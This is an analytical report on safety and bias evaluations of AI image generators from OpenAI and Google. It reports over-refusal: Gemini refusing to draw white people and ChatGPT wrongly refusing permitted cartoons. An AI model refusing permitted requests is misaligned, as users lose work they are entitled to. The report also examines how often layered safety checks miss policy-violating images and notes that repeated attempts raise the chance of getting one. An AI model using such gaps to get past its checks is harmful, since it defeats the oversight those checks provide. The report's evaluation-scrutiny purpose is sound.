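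That explains why the score is below what ordinary use would produce, but not why it is below the red-team score. The prompts may have looked harmless, and the model may have added the offending details itself, as DALL·E 3 did with its picnic scenes. The small effect of the chat model's refusals fits this, because a chat model has little reason to refuse a harmless-looking request. Other possibilities are that OpenAI had adjusted its checks to the red teamers' attacks, or that the grader was too strict with this set.

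The other oddity is the score of 0.999 for 25 red-team examples of illicit instructions. Each example is worth 0.04, so a simple count can give 0.96 or 1 but nothing in between. A simple count couldn't give the not_overrefuse score of 0.959 either.

The scores 0.999 and 0.959 are each exactly 0.001 below a possible score. Programmers often add a tiny amount to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If OpenAI did this and then cut the results to three decimal places instead of rounding them, 25 out of 25 would appear as 0.999 and 24 out of 25 as 0.959. This would mean that OpenAI used all 25 examples as the denominator for not_overrefuse. That would support the estimate of 85 extra refusals per 1,000, unless all 25 requests were allowed. Averaging over many repeated runs could also produce these scores, but then it would be a coincidence that both stayed the same when OpenAI added the chat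 model's refusals.

Whatever the cause, 25 examples are too few to show that the system was safe. A system that failed one time in ten would still pass 25 tests in a row about 7% of the time.

### The rules behind the scores

Both scores measure compliance with OpenAI's policies, so a policy change can change them even if the pictures stay the same. When OpenAI allows a type of picture it used to forbid, those pictures stop counting as unsafe, and refusing to make them starts counting as over-refusal.

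OpenAI replaced DALL·E's block on public figures with an opt-out. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and its rules on sexual, hateful and violent content applied to politicians as to anyone else. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection, so it offered the opt-out to anyone its models could depict.

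OpenAI also loosened its rules on violence, generally allowing it in artistic or fictional settings while trying to block photorealistic gore in some contexts. It allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings if the picture did not endorse an extremist cause. Jang adds that the model had previously refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. In her view, those refusals wrongly implied that such features were offensive.

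OpenAI was more cautious about living artists and refused requests for pictures in their style. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, the same rule appears in the DALL·E 3 system card of 2023. But Fortune (2025) quotes a company statement that OpenAI "permits broader studio styles", which allowed the wave of Ghibli-style images. Futurism points out that Hayao Miyazaki, who pioneered what most people recognize as the Ghibli look, is still alive. The rule should therefore block requests that name Miyazaki, but users can get much the same picture by naming his studio.

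The chat model did not follow these rules reliably. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that some requests for Ghibli-style pictures produced a picture and others a copyright warning. It suggests that the warnings came from the language model's own behaviour, not a deliberate restriction. In GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, ChatGPT refused to draw a cartoon of Donald Trump, saying it could not make images of real people, including public figures, although OpenAI's new policy allowed such pictures. A few anecdotes can't establish a rate of wrongful refusals, but such refusals lower the not_overrefuse score.

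### The dispute over looser rules

Jang mainly argues that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create. She also objects to weighing small everyday pleasures, such as a good meme, against hypothetical worst cases, because the pleasures will always seem too trivial to justify the risk. People notice the harm a new feature does but not the jokes, lessons and drawings that a refusal prevents. Jang quotes a colleague's remark that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything". The over-refusal scores support her to the extent that they reveal some of the loss that people don't notice.

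However, a ratio of five refusals to one unsafe image does not reflect that the two harm different people. Someone whose request the chatbot wrongly refuses loses a picture, and can often reword the request or use another program. The subject of a convincing fake may never have used ChatGPT, gains nothing from its permissiveness, and may not find out about the picture until others have seen it.

The technology site BGR rejects satire as a justification. It argues that cartoonists could mock politicians before ChatGPT existed, and that viewers recognize a cartoon as a joke but can mistake a realistic picture for news. This is a good argument against photorealistic pictures of politicians but a weaker one against cartoons. OpenAI could therefore permit the joke but change the style of the picture, as it later did for some election images.

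Critics also doubted that the opt-out would protect many people. BGR asked where the list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before launch. In April, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) remarked that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know they could. An opt-out also requires people to act before anyone has harmed them, and separately with every company that offers an image generator.

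The dispute returned in July 2026, when Meta let users of its Muse Image model put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that account holders had to opt out if they objected and got no notice when someone used their likeness. The consumer group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy, while Meta pointed to built-in protections. Meta's feature affected a far larger number of private individuals than OpenAI's rule on public figures, and private individuals are less likely than public figures to have staff who watch for misuse.

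The Decoder notes that rivals such as xAI had fewer restrictions, which may also have put pressure on OpenAI to match them. Jang's arguments could still be right, but this possible pressure is a reason to check them against what happened later.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's July 2025 guidelines, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, kept the opt-out for public figures, who are directed to a form. The guidelines also forbid users to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That wording allows an obvious caricature of a senator but not a believable fake photograph. These rules apply to users, and OpenAI's software can enforce them only when it detects a violation.

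OpenAI moved further towards requiring consent for video. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* reports that the company launched its Sora 2 model with an opt-out for celebrities, but that Altman announced a change to opt-in after a wave of inappropriate videos.

OpenAI also relaxed some restrictions during 2025 on adult bodies in nonsexual situations, according to a WIRED report relayed in The Star's *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025). In limited tests, WIRED found that simple requests to mainstream chatbots could turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. The erotic-content scores from March 2025 are a poor guide to the product later that year because both the rules and the software had changed.

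OpenAI made its biggest change to political images shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, it announced that pictures that show election interference or might discourage voting would be drawn as cartoons instead of realistic photographs. A user can still make a political point, but the picture is less useful as false evidence. If this works, it avoids part of the trade-off in the addendum, because the system can make an image safer without refusing the request.

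Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, found that the protection did not always work, although a CNET reporter had seen it work as intended. Gemini refused Pearl's request, which is safer but would also stop a satirist. Pearl cites the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, which reported in October that OpenAI had "significantly improved" its protections against election disinformation since August.

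The cartoon rule does not cover every misleading political picture. Later that month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that OpenAI's new generator made images repeating false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). NewsGuard also found in December that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026).

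In OpenAI's own September 2026 tests, fewer than 1% of political prompts gave the user an image that OpenAI's grader marked as breaking the company's rules. This result and NewsGuard's can both be correct, because NewsGuard instead tested whether ChatGPT would illustrate false claims.

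## Gemini's images of people: the 2024 pause, bias tests and Google's later model cards

In February 2024, Gemini made false pictures for users who, unlike NewsGuard's testers, had not asked for them. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who wanted historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". The company had paused the feature by 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

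The two scores that OpenAI later used for GPT-4o would have measured only half of this failure. The refusals would have lowered not_overrefuse, but a picture of a Black Viking breaks no content policy, so a system could draw one every time and still score 1 on both measures. Finding these errors requires a separate test of who appears in the pictures.

### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Search, gave Google's own account the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and launched it three weeks earlier. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as producing sexual or violent pictures. Google also wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a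 range of people, because Gemini's users live all over the world.

Raghavan gave two causes. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the Vikings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive, which explains the refusals. He did not describe how the tuning worked. Google may have changed the image model itself or had Gemini add details to the prompt, as GPT-4 did for DALL·E 3 when a prompt did not specify people's attributes.

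Google responded by switching off all pictures of people, including kinds that had drawn no complaints, such as pictures of dog walkers. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not say what Google would test or what result would be good enough. Google began restoring the feature in late August 2024, about six months after the pause, with a newer model, Imagen 3. At first, only paying subscribers could use it.

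### Why one adjustment cannot serve every prompt

When a user asks for "a doctor", the person could be of any sex or ethnicity, so a system that draws a white man every time leaves out most of the world's doctors. Adding variety regardless of the prompt will improve these pictures, but it will also make pictures of "the founding fathers" of the United States inaccurate, because they were white men.

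Suppose a system always draws people from one ethnic group, and its developer adds a rule that gives each person a 40% chance of having their group picked again at random from four. The original group is one of the four, so 30% of doctors will be drawn from another group. Each founding father will also have a 30% chance of being drawn with the wrong ethnicity. In a picture of five founders, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

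A bias toward showing doctors as men is hard to notice, because it appears only when someone makes many pictures and counts. A single screenshot of a Black Nazi soldier, however, is enough to embarrass a company. Public complaints are therefore a poor guide to which kind of error is more common, and the examples from February 2024 do not show how often Gemini made either.

Raghavan wrote that users should get what they ask for when a prompt names a person's group, as in "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog". OpenAI takes the same view even when the result is historically false. A poster for a musical with a Black George Washington is correct if the user asked for it, but wrong if the user asked only for George Washington. A tester therefore needs to see the prompt to judge the picture.

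### Measuring variety

In March 2025, OpenAI published measurements for open prompts in its addendum on GPT-4o's image feature. The prompts described one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", or a group, such as three construction workers. An automated test sorted the people in the pictures by gender, race and skin tone.

When the prompt described one person, GPT-4o drew men 79% of the time and women 21%, compared with 86% and 14% for DALL·E 3. The test classed 67% of the people GPT-4o drew as white, down from 90% for DALL·E 3, and 19% as Black, up from zero.

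OpenAI considers two other measures more useful. It ran each prompt 20 times and counted the prompts that gave more than one class, for example one woman and 19 men. It also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the classes, from 0 (all in one class) to 1 (equal shares). The arrows run from DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o.

| Attribute | Prompt describes | Prompts giving more than one class | Entropy |
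|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | one person | 35% → 46% | 0.17 → 0.27 |
| Gender | a group | 95% → 100% | 0.82 → 0.95 |
| Race | one person | 52% → 85% | 0.13 → 0.36 |
| Race | a group | 80% → 100% | 0.27 → 0.50 |
| Skin tone | one person | 61% → 96% | 0.18 → 0.50 |
| Skin tone | a group | 89% → 100% | 0.26 → 0.61 |

GPT-4o did better in every row. However, the percentage of prompts with more than one class is a lenient measure, because a prompt passes if just one of its 20 pictures differs from the rest. A model that drew women only 5% of the time on every prompt would still pass on about 64% of prompts (1 − 0.95²⁰), and on over 99% with 100 pictures per prompt. Results from tests with different numbers of pictures per prompt are therefore not comparable.

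Scores can also rise while a group is missing. GPT-4o produced more than one skin tone for 96% of the prompts that asked for a single person, but the share of people with very dark skin rounded to 0%, as it had for DALL·E 3. The share of Southeast Asians was also 0% for both models.

Entropy's limitation is that it doesn't show which group is overrepresented. A model that drew women 79% of the time would get the same score as one that drew men 79% of the time. Neither measure compares the pictures with a real population, and OpenAI says there is no single correct balance. OpenAI eventually aims to match images from open prompts more closely to the user's location. That would need a different test, since a model that drew mostly Japanese people for users in Japan would score low on entropy for race.

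### What the entropy figure reveals

For k classes with shares p₁ to pₖ, entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the divisor is 1. The 79% and 21% split gives

H = −(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.269 + 0.473 ≈ 0.74.

OpenAI reported 0.27. A difference in scale cannot explain the gap, because OpenAI reported 0.95 for groups, close to the 0.99 that the same formula gives for the groups' split of 56% men and 44% women.

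OpenAI probably calculated entropy separately for each prompt and averaged the results. If a model always draws doctors as men and nurses as women, the pooled pictures are half men and half women, so their entropy is 1, but the entropy for each prompt is 0. The gap between 0.74 and 0.27 would then mean that the pictures for a single prompt are much more one-sided than the pooled pictures. This is an inference because OpenAI does not describe the calculation, but its other figures fit.

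For 54% of the prompts about one person, all 20 pictures showed the same gender, so their entropy was 0. The average across all these prompts was 0.27, so the other 46% must have averaged about 0.59, roughly the entropy of 17 pictures of one gender and three of the other. If 40 out of 100 prompts produced only men, 14 produced only women and 46 produced 17 men and three women each, women would make up 20.9% of the pictures and the average entropy would be 0.28, both very close to what OpenAI reported.

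A user who asks for one picture of a doctor may therefore have a chance of seeing a woman well below the overall 21%. Race appears to depend less on the prompt. Across seven racial categories, GPT-4o's pooled shares give an entropy of about 0.53, while the reported average for a single prompt is 0.36. The average prompt has about two thirds of the pooled variety for race, compared with a little over a third for gender.

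GPT-4o drew groups with nearly equal numbers of men and women, so it could vary gender, but it mostly didn't when drawing one person. Tests that used only group prompts would therefore have missed most of the gender bias.

### Measuring historical accuracy

For prompts with a fixed answer, OpenAI measured how often the people in the pictures had the expected attributes. Its examples are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. The ideal entropy on such prompts is 0.

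GPT-4o thus improved on DALL·E 3 in both variety and historical accuracy. A system can improve both if it can distinguish prompts that leave people's appearance open from those that determine it. GPT-4o's native image generation may help, because the network that generates the image also has the language model's knowledge of history, but OpenAI did not test what caused the improvement.

OpenAI says GPT-4o "saturates" the test, meaning that its score is too close to the top to show much further progress. But if three in 100 pictures are wrong and errors are independent, a teacher who makes 20 pictures for a lesson still has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong picture.

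The test also leaves out the hardest cases, because OpenAI chose subjects whose correct depiction has no variation. Many historical subjects are partly mixed. The British Empire's forces in the Second World War included millions of Indian and African soldiers, so a picture of its troops with a Sikh soldier can be accurate, but one of a German tank crew with a Sikh soldier would almost certainly be wrong. A test of such prompts would need an acceptable range for each one, so historians would have to help write the answers.

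OpenAI's bias results include no score for prompts that name a group, the kind Gemini had most conspicuously refused. The class shares would not reveal such refusals either. The chat model sometimes did not call DALL·E 3, so no picture was produced, and OpenAI rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. If a system refused every request for a white veterinarian, the same rescaling would remove those refusals from the figures.

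### What Google publishes

Google advertises its newer models as suitable for "historically accurate scenes". The phrase is in all three image model cards discussed below, but none gives a score for historical accuracy or for variety in pictures of people.

The launch of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, brought Gemini millions of downloads. The model shares a model card with the Gemini 2.5 Flash language model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists that card as updated on 26 September 2025, a month after the launch. Google's later image models have their own cards.

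The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro Image gives detailed results on image quality. People compared pictures from five models, and Google converted their choices into Elo ratings. For infographics, Google's model scored 1268 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 scored 1087, a lead that corresponds to winning about 74% of comparisons. The card has 16 rows of these ratings, with margins of error.

Its safety section has no results for images. Google DeepMind lists the kinds of checks it ran, including automated and human tests during training, red teaming by specialists, and a review before release. Evaluators from outside the model's development team also tested it, though Google does not describe them as independent of the company. The section does not state how many prompts the tests used or how often the model failed.

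The two later cards follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for Nano Banana 2, includes an automated diversity rating, but it covers the style of "non-natural images", not the people in them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) contains 130 quality ratings but no failure rate for any of the six categories of harmful content that Google lists.

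Google does publish some unflattering numbers. In the June card's main text-to-image test, an OpenAI model scored 1122 and Google's best scored 1080. Google also has safety data of some kind, since it mentions in all three cards that it has worked to reduce false positives and negatives in its automated tests. On its product page for Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind says it evaluates "representation" as well as child safety. Google could publish a few totals from those evaluations without giving attackers the prompts.

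All three cards refer readers to the card of the underlying language model. The Nano Banana 2 card refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which does contain safety figures. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the result changed by −3.1% on a test of text answers and by −2.3% on a test of text answers to pictures, but neither test covers image generation.

These figures also show changes without giving the starting rate. If they are percentage points, a fall of 3.1 could mean the violation rate went from 4% to 0.9% or from 40% to 36.9%. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o leave many questions open, but readers can use them to estimate how many test prompts in 1,000 produced a violative image.

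Google relies partly on inference to judge whether its image models pose the most severe dangers. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google tested the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached none of them. It concluded that Flash Image, which it expected to perform similarly, and Flash-Lite Image, which it found less capable, were unlikely to reach them either. This inference is reasonable for abilities that depend on general knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't apply to bias or sexual images of real people, because a weaker language model can still be attached to a very good image generator.

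Google has released newer models since June. Its index has a card for Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026, and *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) announced another model on 8 December, with more precise edits and characters that stay consistent over many turns. Editing needs its own bias test because an uploaded photograph fixes the person's appearance. If a user asks only for a new background and the model also lightens the person's skin, that is an error. In its earlier cards, Google admits that likenesses are "not always perfect" and reports ratings for character editing, but it does not break the ratings down by skin tone.

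### What an outsider can check

Outsiders cannot verify Google's internal safety tests from these cards, because the cards contain no results to reproduce. They also cannot reproduce OpenAI's bias tests without the full set of prompts and the program that labelled the pictures, but they can check OpenAI's published numbers against one another, as in the entropy calculation.

Outsiders can, however, test the product themselves. A small test would use 50 prompts that leave a person's group unspecified, 50 where history determines who should appear, and 50 that name a group. Running each prompt 20 times would give 3,000 pictures, which people would label without knowing which system made them. The tester would also record every refusal and compare the refusal rates for "a white veterinarian" and "a Black veterinarian".

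The number of prompts would limit the precision more than the number of pictures. Even with a thousand historical pictures, a model that always gets one of the 50 subjects wrong loses two points. DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o differed by only five points, so a different choice of subjects could change a good part of that gap.

Such a test measures the whole product, so it could not show whether the image model, a rewritten prompt or a filter had caused a fault. Its results would also go out of date. Raghavan said Gemini had grown more cautious over time, which a single test at launch could easily have missed. Google's index lists four cards for Gemini image models between November 2025 and October 2026, so an outside tester would have had to run the same prompts about once every three months to cover each one.

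## ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 2.6, 2026: how much each safety layer catches

OpenAI's system cards give failure rates for its image models, while Google's model cards do not. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published on 21 April 2026, counts the policy-violating images that each layer of the safety stack would have stopped. The card for Images 2.5, published on 8 September, breaks down results by nine types of content instead of by safety layer, and reports tests of whether the differences between models could be due to chance.

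### The April test, line by line

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke violations of its policy and ran them in instant mode, where the model generates images without a separate reasoning stage, and in thinking mode, where it reasons first and can search the web. OpenAI recorded what each layer would have caught from the same set of violating images, which included images that the prompt layer would normally have prevented.

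| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| At least one layer caught (combined recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
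| Unsafe-shown rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The first percentages, 22.0% and 6.7%, are the shares of all images that broke the policy, whether or not a check caught them. This reading follows the card's definitions, although OpenAI's commentary at one point calls the figures rates of "blocking". The next five rows give shares of only the images that broke the policy. The last row again gives shares of all images, derived from OpenAI's "safe output" scores of 99.1% and 99.2%.

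In instant mode, 2,427 of the 3,112 images were harmless, even though OpenAI designed the prompts to produce violations. The model may have toned the requests down, or some prompts may have been less provocative than OpenAI intended.

Both layers caught 469 of the 685 violative images. The image layer alone caught another 129, the prompt layer alone caught 60 (8.8% of the total), and neither caught the remaining 27. The number of violative images reaching the user would have risen from 27 to 87 without the prompt layer, or to 156 without the image layer.

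The layers also made fairly different mistakes. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer caught and 69% of those it missed, so an image that got past one check was only slightly more likely to get past the other. If the two layers' mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 images would have escaped both, a little below the actual 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, compared with an actual 58.

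The table has no column for refusals by the chat model, which accounted for many of GPT-4o's wrongful refusals in 2025. It also does not show how many of the 2,427 harmless images the checks would have blocked, so readers cannot calculate the checks' precision. "Safe output" includes every harmless image, whether or not the user would have received it.

### What counts as a consensus

OpenAI does not say whether the grader's "consensus" of ten judgements means a majority or all ten. The difference hardly matters for blatant images, but many policy violations are borderline. If the grader has an 80% chance of marking an image as violative in each judgement, at least six of the ten judgements would mark it as violative 97% of the time, but all ten would do so only 11% of the time. A unanimity rule would therefore remove most such images from the 685, and probably some from the 27 as well.

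The grader can also miss the same violations as the image layer, since both are models that judge images against the same company's policies. The table counts these images as harmless. If 1% of the 2,427 images that passed the grader violated the policies, and both layers had let them through, the number of violating images shown to users would rise from 27 to 51, and the unsafe-shown rate would almost double to 1.64%. Comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a sample of images would show how large this error is, but the card does not include such a comparison.

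### Why recall fell and the unsafe-shown rate did not

Recall was 96.1% in instant mode and only 87.5% in thinking mode, yet almost the same share of prompts ended with a violative image on the user's screen. The unsafe-shown rate depends on how many violative images the model draws as well as on how many the checks miss:

unsafe-shown rate = (violative images ÷ all images) × (missed images ÷ violative images).

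The model drew a violative image that the checks missed in 0.87% of cases in instant mode (685/3,112 × 27/685) and 0.84% in thinking mode (464/6,944 × 58/464). In thinking mode, the model drew violative images less than a third as often as in instant mode, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of them, so the overall rates were nearly the same.

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violative images to Safe Completions, its name for training the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures. A request for a gory murder scene might produce a picture of a detective standing in a doorway.

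Scaled down to 3,112 images for comparison, the thinking results would include about 208 violative images, of which the checks would catch 182 and miss 26. Thinking mode would therefore generate about 477 fewer violative images, but the number reaching users would fall only from 27 to 26.

The likely reason is that the thinking model and the checks both recognize blatant requests easily. The thinking model responds to these requests by drawing something else, but the checks would have caught most of those images anyway. The remaining requests are more ambiguous or better disguised. The prompt layer's recall fell the most, from 77% to 48%, which fits this explanation if the remaining prompts sounded innocent. But thinking mode can also put researched facts into its pictures, and the image layer may be worse at judging those. OpenAI would have to compare the modes prompt by prompt to separate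 the two explanations.

Even if Safe Completions barely changed the unsafe-shown rate, it has other advantages. Users get a picture instead of a refusal, and the system depends less on its checks. The April counts show what would have happened if a layer had failed completely:

| Layers working | Unsafe-shown rate, instant | Unsafe-shown rate, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
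| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% | 6.7% |

With both layers out of action, instant mode would show more than three times as many violative images as thinking mode.

### Repeated prompts

OpenAI tested the two modes differently. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violative images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall more accurately, so the thinking-mode column has 6,944 images. Two full runs would produce 6,224, which leaves 720 extra images, and OpenAI does not say which prompts it ran more often. If it favoured prompts that had already produced violations, the 6.7% would be too high.

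Repeating a prompt also provides less information than writing a new one. The prompt layer receives the same text each time and will usually give the same result, so its 222 catches may come from only about 100 different prompts. The 58 missed images could come from 58 prompts that each failed once or from about 26 that failed every time. The 95% interval for the unsafe-shown rate would be about 0.6% to 1.1% if all the images were independent, and about 0.5% to 1.2% if the repeats added no information.

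The difference between 0.87% and 0.84% is far too small to matter in either case. The fall in recall, however, would be very unlikely to arise by chance even if OpenAI had only as much information as one run provides.

### The September test

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and retested Images 2.0 for comparison. Each prompt had one of three outcomes.

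| Model | Harmless image | Blocked | Violative image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

OpenAI labels both harmless images and blocks "higher is better", but the three outcomes add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. A model that drew a harmless picture for every prompt would be the safest of all, yet it would score 0% on blocking. Only the last column clearly shows how often the system failed.

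Sunburst's unsafe-shown rate is a third lower than Images 2.0's, but OpenAI reports that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant, either overall or for any type of content. It used the exact McNemar test, which suits experiments where two models get the same prompts.

The test ignores prompts on which both models succeeded or both failed, because these do not favour either model. Let n be the number of prompts on which exactly one model failed, and k the number of failures by the model that failed less often on those prompts. If the models were equally safe, each of the n failures would be as likely to belong to one as to the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is

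p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. (If the split is exactly even, p is 1.) OpenAI marks a result as significant when p is below 0.05.

For example, the failure rates for sexual content look very different, at 2.07% for Images 2.0 and 0.52% for Sunburst. These rates are consistent with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst out of 193 prompts. If the two models failed on different prompts, then n = 5 and k = 1, so p = 2 × (1 + 5)/32, or 0.375. Two equally safe models would show a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

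### How small the samples are

OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary and affect precision, but it does not publish them. Only some sample sizes could produce the reported percentages. For each type of content, the smallest sample size that fits all the percentages is listed below.

| Content | Smallest sample that fits | Violative images shown: Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
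| Hate | 555 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Extremism | 39 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 265 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Political | 282 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Abuse | 118 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 245 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Other | 913 | 15 | 14 | 19 |

Some samples could be larger than this, but not all of them. If the whole test had been twice this size with the same overall percentages, the difference between Sunburst and Images 2.0 would have been statistically significant, and OpenAI says it was not.

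Images 2.0 had fewer than six failures in six of the nine rows, so even a successor with no failures could not have shown a significant improvement there. Five failures against none gives p = 0.0625, just too high to be significant, while six against none gives p = 0.031.

For extremism, both versions of Images 2.5 have an unsafe-shown rate of 0.00%, which looks like a perfect record. If the sample was 39 prompts, the largest failure rate that is still compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence, is the r for which

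(1 − r)³⁹ = 0.05.

With no failures on 39 extremist prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 7.4%. The result therefore rules out a system that fails on one extremist prompt in ten, but not one that fails on one in twenty. A system that still failed at the 2.56% rate of Images 2.0 would get through 39 prompts without an error 36% of the time. OpenAI would need about 300 prompts without a failure to show that the true rate was below 1%.

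The same uncertainty applies where the new models did worse. On wrongdoing, the unsafe-shown rate rose from 2.45% for Images 2.0 to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. OpenAI correctly notes that "minor regressions are not statistically significant", but this does not show that the models are equally safe, because Sunburst's seven failures in 245 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

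### What the September results do establish

Some differences in the other two columns are significant. Both Images 2.5 models turned more prompts into harmless images than Images 2.0 did, and the checks blocked fewer. The change was clearest for hate, where the share of harmless images rose from 82.7% with Images 2.0 to 87.7% with Sunburst and 89.5% with Flare.

OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Ten rows, two new models and three outcomes make 60 comparisons, of which about three would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance if nothing had changed, but 12 passed. These 12 form six pairs, because each increase in harmless images comes with a matching fall in blocks, but even six pairs are hard to explain by chance. Images 2.5 thus continued the pattern seen in thinking mode, where the model itself more often avoids the violation, again with no proven effect on what users saw.

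Safety also depends on the checks much more for some types of content than for others. On sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a harmless image 10.4% of the time, and the checks blocked 89.1%. On political prompts, 90.4% of the images were harmless and the checks blocked 9.2%. A fault in the checks would therefore be most serious for sexual content, although its unsafe-shown rate is among the lowest.

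Of the wrongdoing prompts that did not lead to a harmless image, 22% ended with a violative image on the screen, the highest share of any category, compared with less than 1% for sexual content. One possible reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, while a forged receipt looks much like a real one.

The "other" row is the hardest to interpret because it combines religious satire with jailbreaks and compromising pictures of real people. It contains almost 30% of the prompts and 15 of the 34 violative images that Sunburst showed, but a reader cannot tell whether those 15 were jokes about a prophet or fake nudes of a private person. Splitting the row would make the overall rate much more informative.

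The lack of significance also implies that Sunburst and Images 2.0 failed on mostly different prompts. Their overall rates fit 34 and 51 failures, respectively. If the models had shared many failures, their results would have differed on few prompts, and a gap of 17 failures would have been significant. For p to stay above 0.05, they can have shared fewer than ten failures, so at least 25 of Sunburst's 34 failures were on prompts that Images 2.0 handled safely.

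This suggests that the prompts that defeated one model are a poor guide to which prompts will defeat the next. Some failures may also depend on luck, so the same prompt could produce a violative image on one attempt and not on another. If every adversarial prompt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing a violative image on each attempt, a user would need 64 attempts for an even chance of getting one. Real prompts surely differ in their chances, and a provider could notice someone who tries 64 times. A test that runs each prompt once cannot measure the risk from repeated attempts, but repeated runs like those in April could, if OpenAI reported how many prompts produced a violative image at least once.

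### One model with two scores

In the September test, Sunburst had an unsafe-shown rate of 1.09% in instant mode, a third lower than Images 2.0's 1.64%. Images 2.0's rate was 0.87% in April, so comparing Sunburst with that earlier result would make the new model look a quarter worse.

OpenAI may have reused its April prompts in September, in which case harder prompts would not explain the increase. The three overall rates in September fit 34, 44 and 51 failures out of 3,112 prompts, exactly the number of prompts in April. Only about one in 30 totals of this size would fit all three percentages, and the samples in the table above add up to 3,077, which is close. If the prompts were the same, the number of violative images shown by Images 2.0 rose from 27 to 51 on the same list, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 tries.

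If the prompts were the same, something else must have changed, such as the grader, the policy or the settings of the checks. A change in the grader alone could account for the increase if it reclassified 24 of the images that passed in April. OpenAI also does not say whether the September baseline ran in instant or thinking mode.

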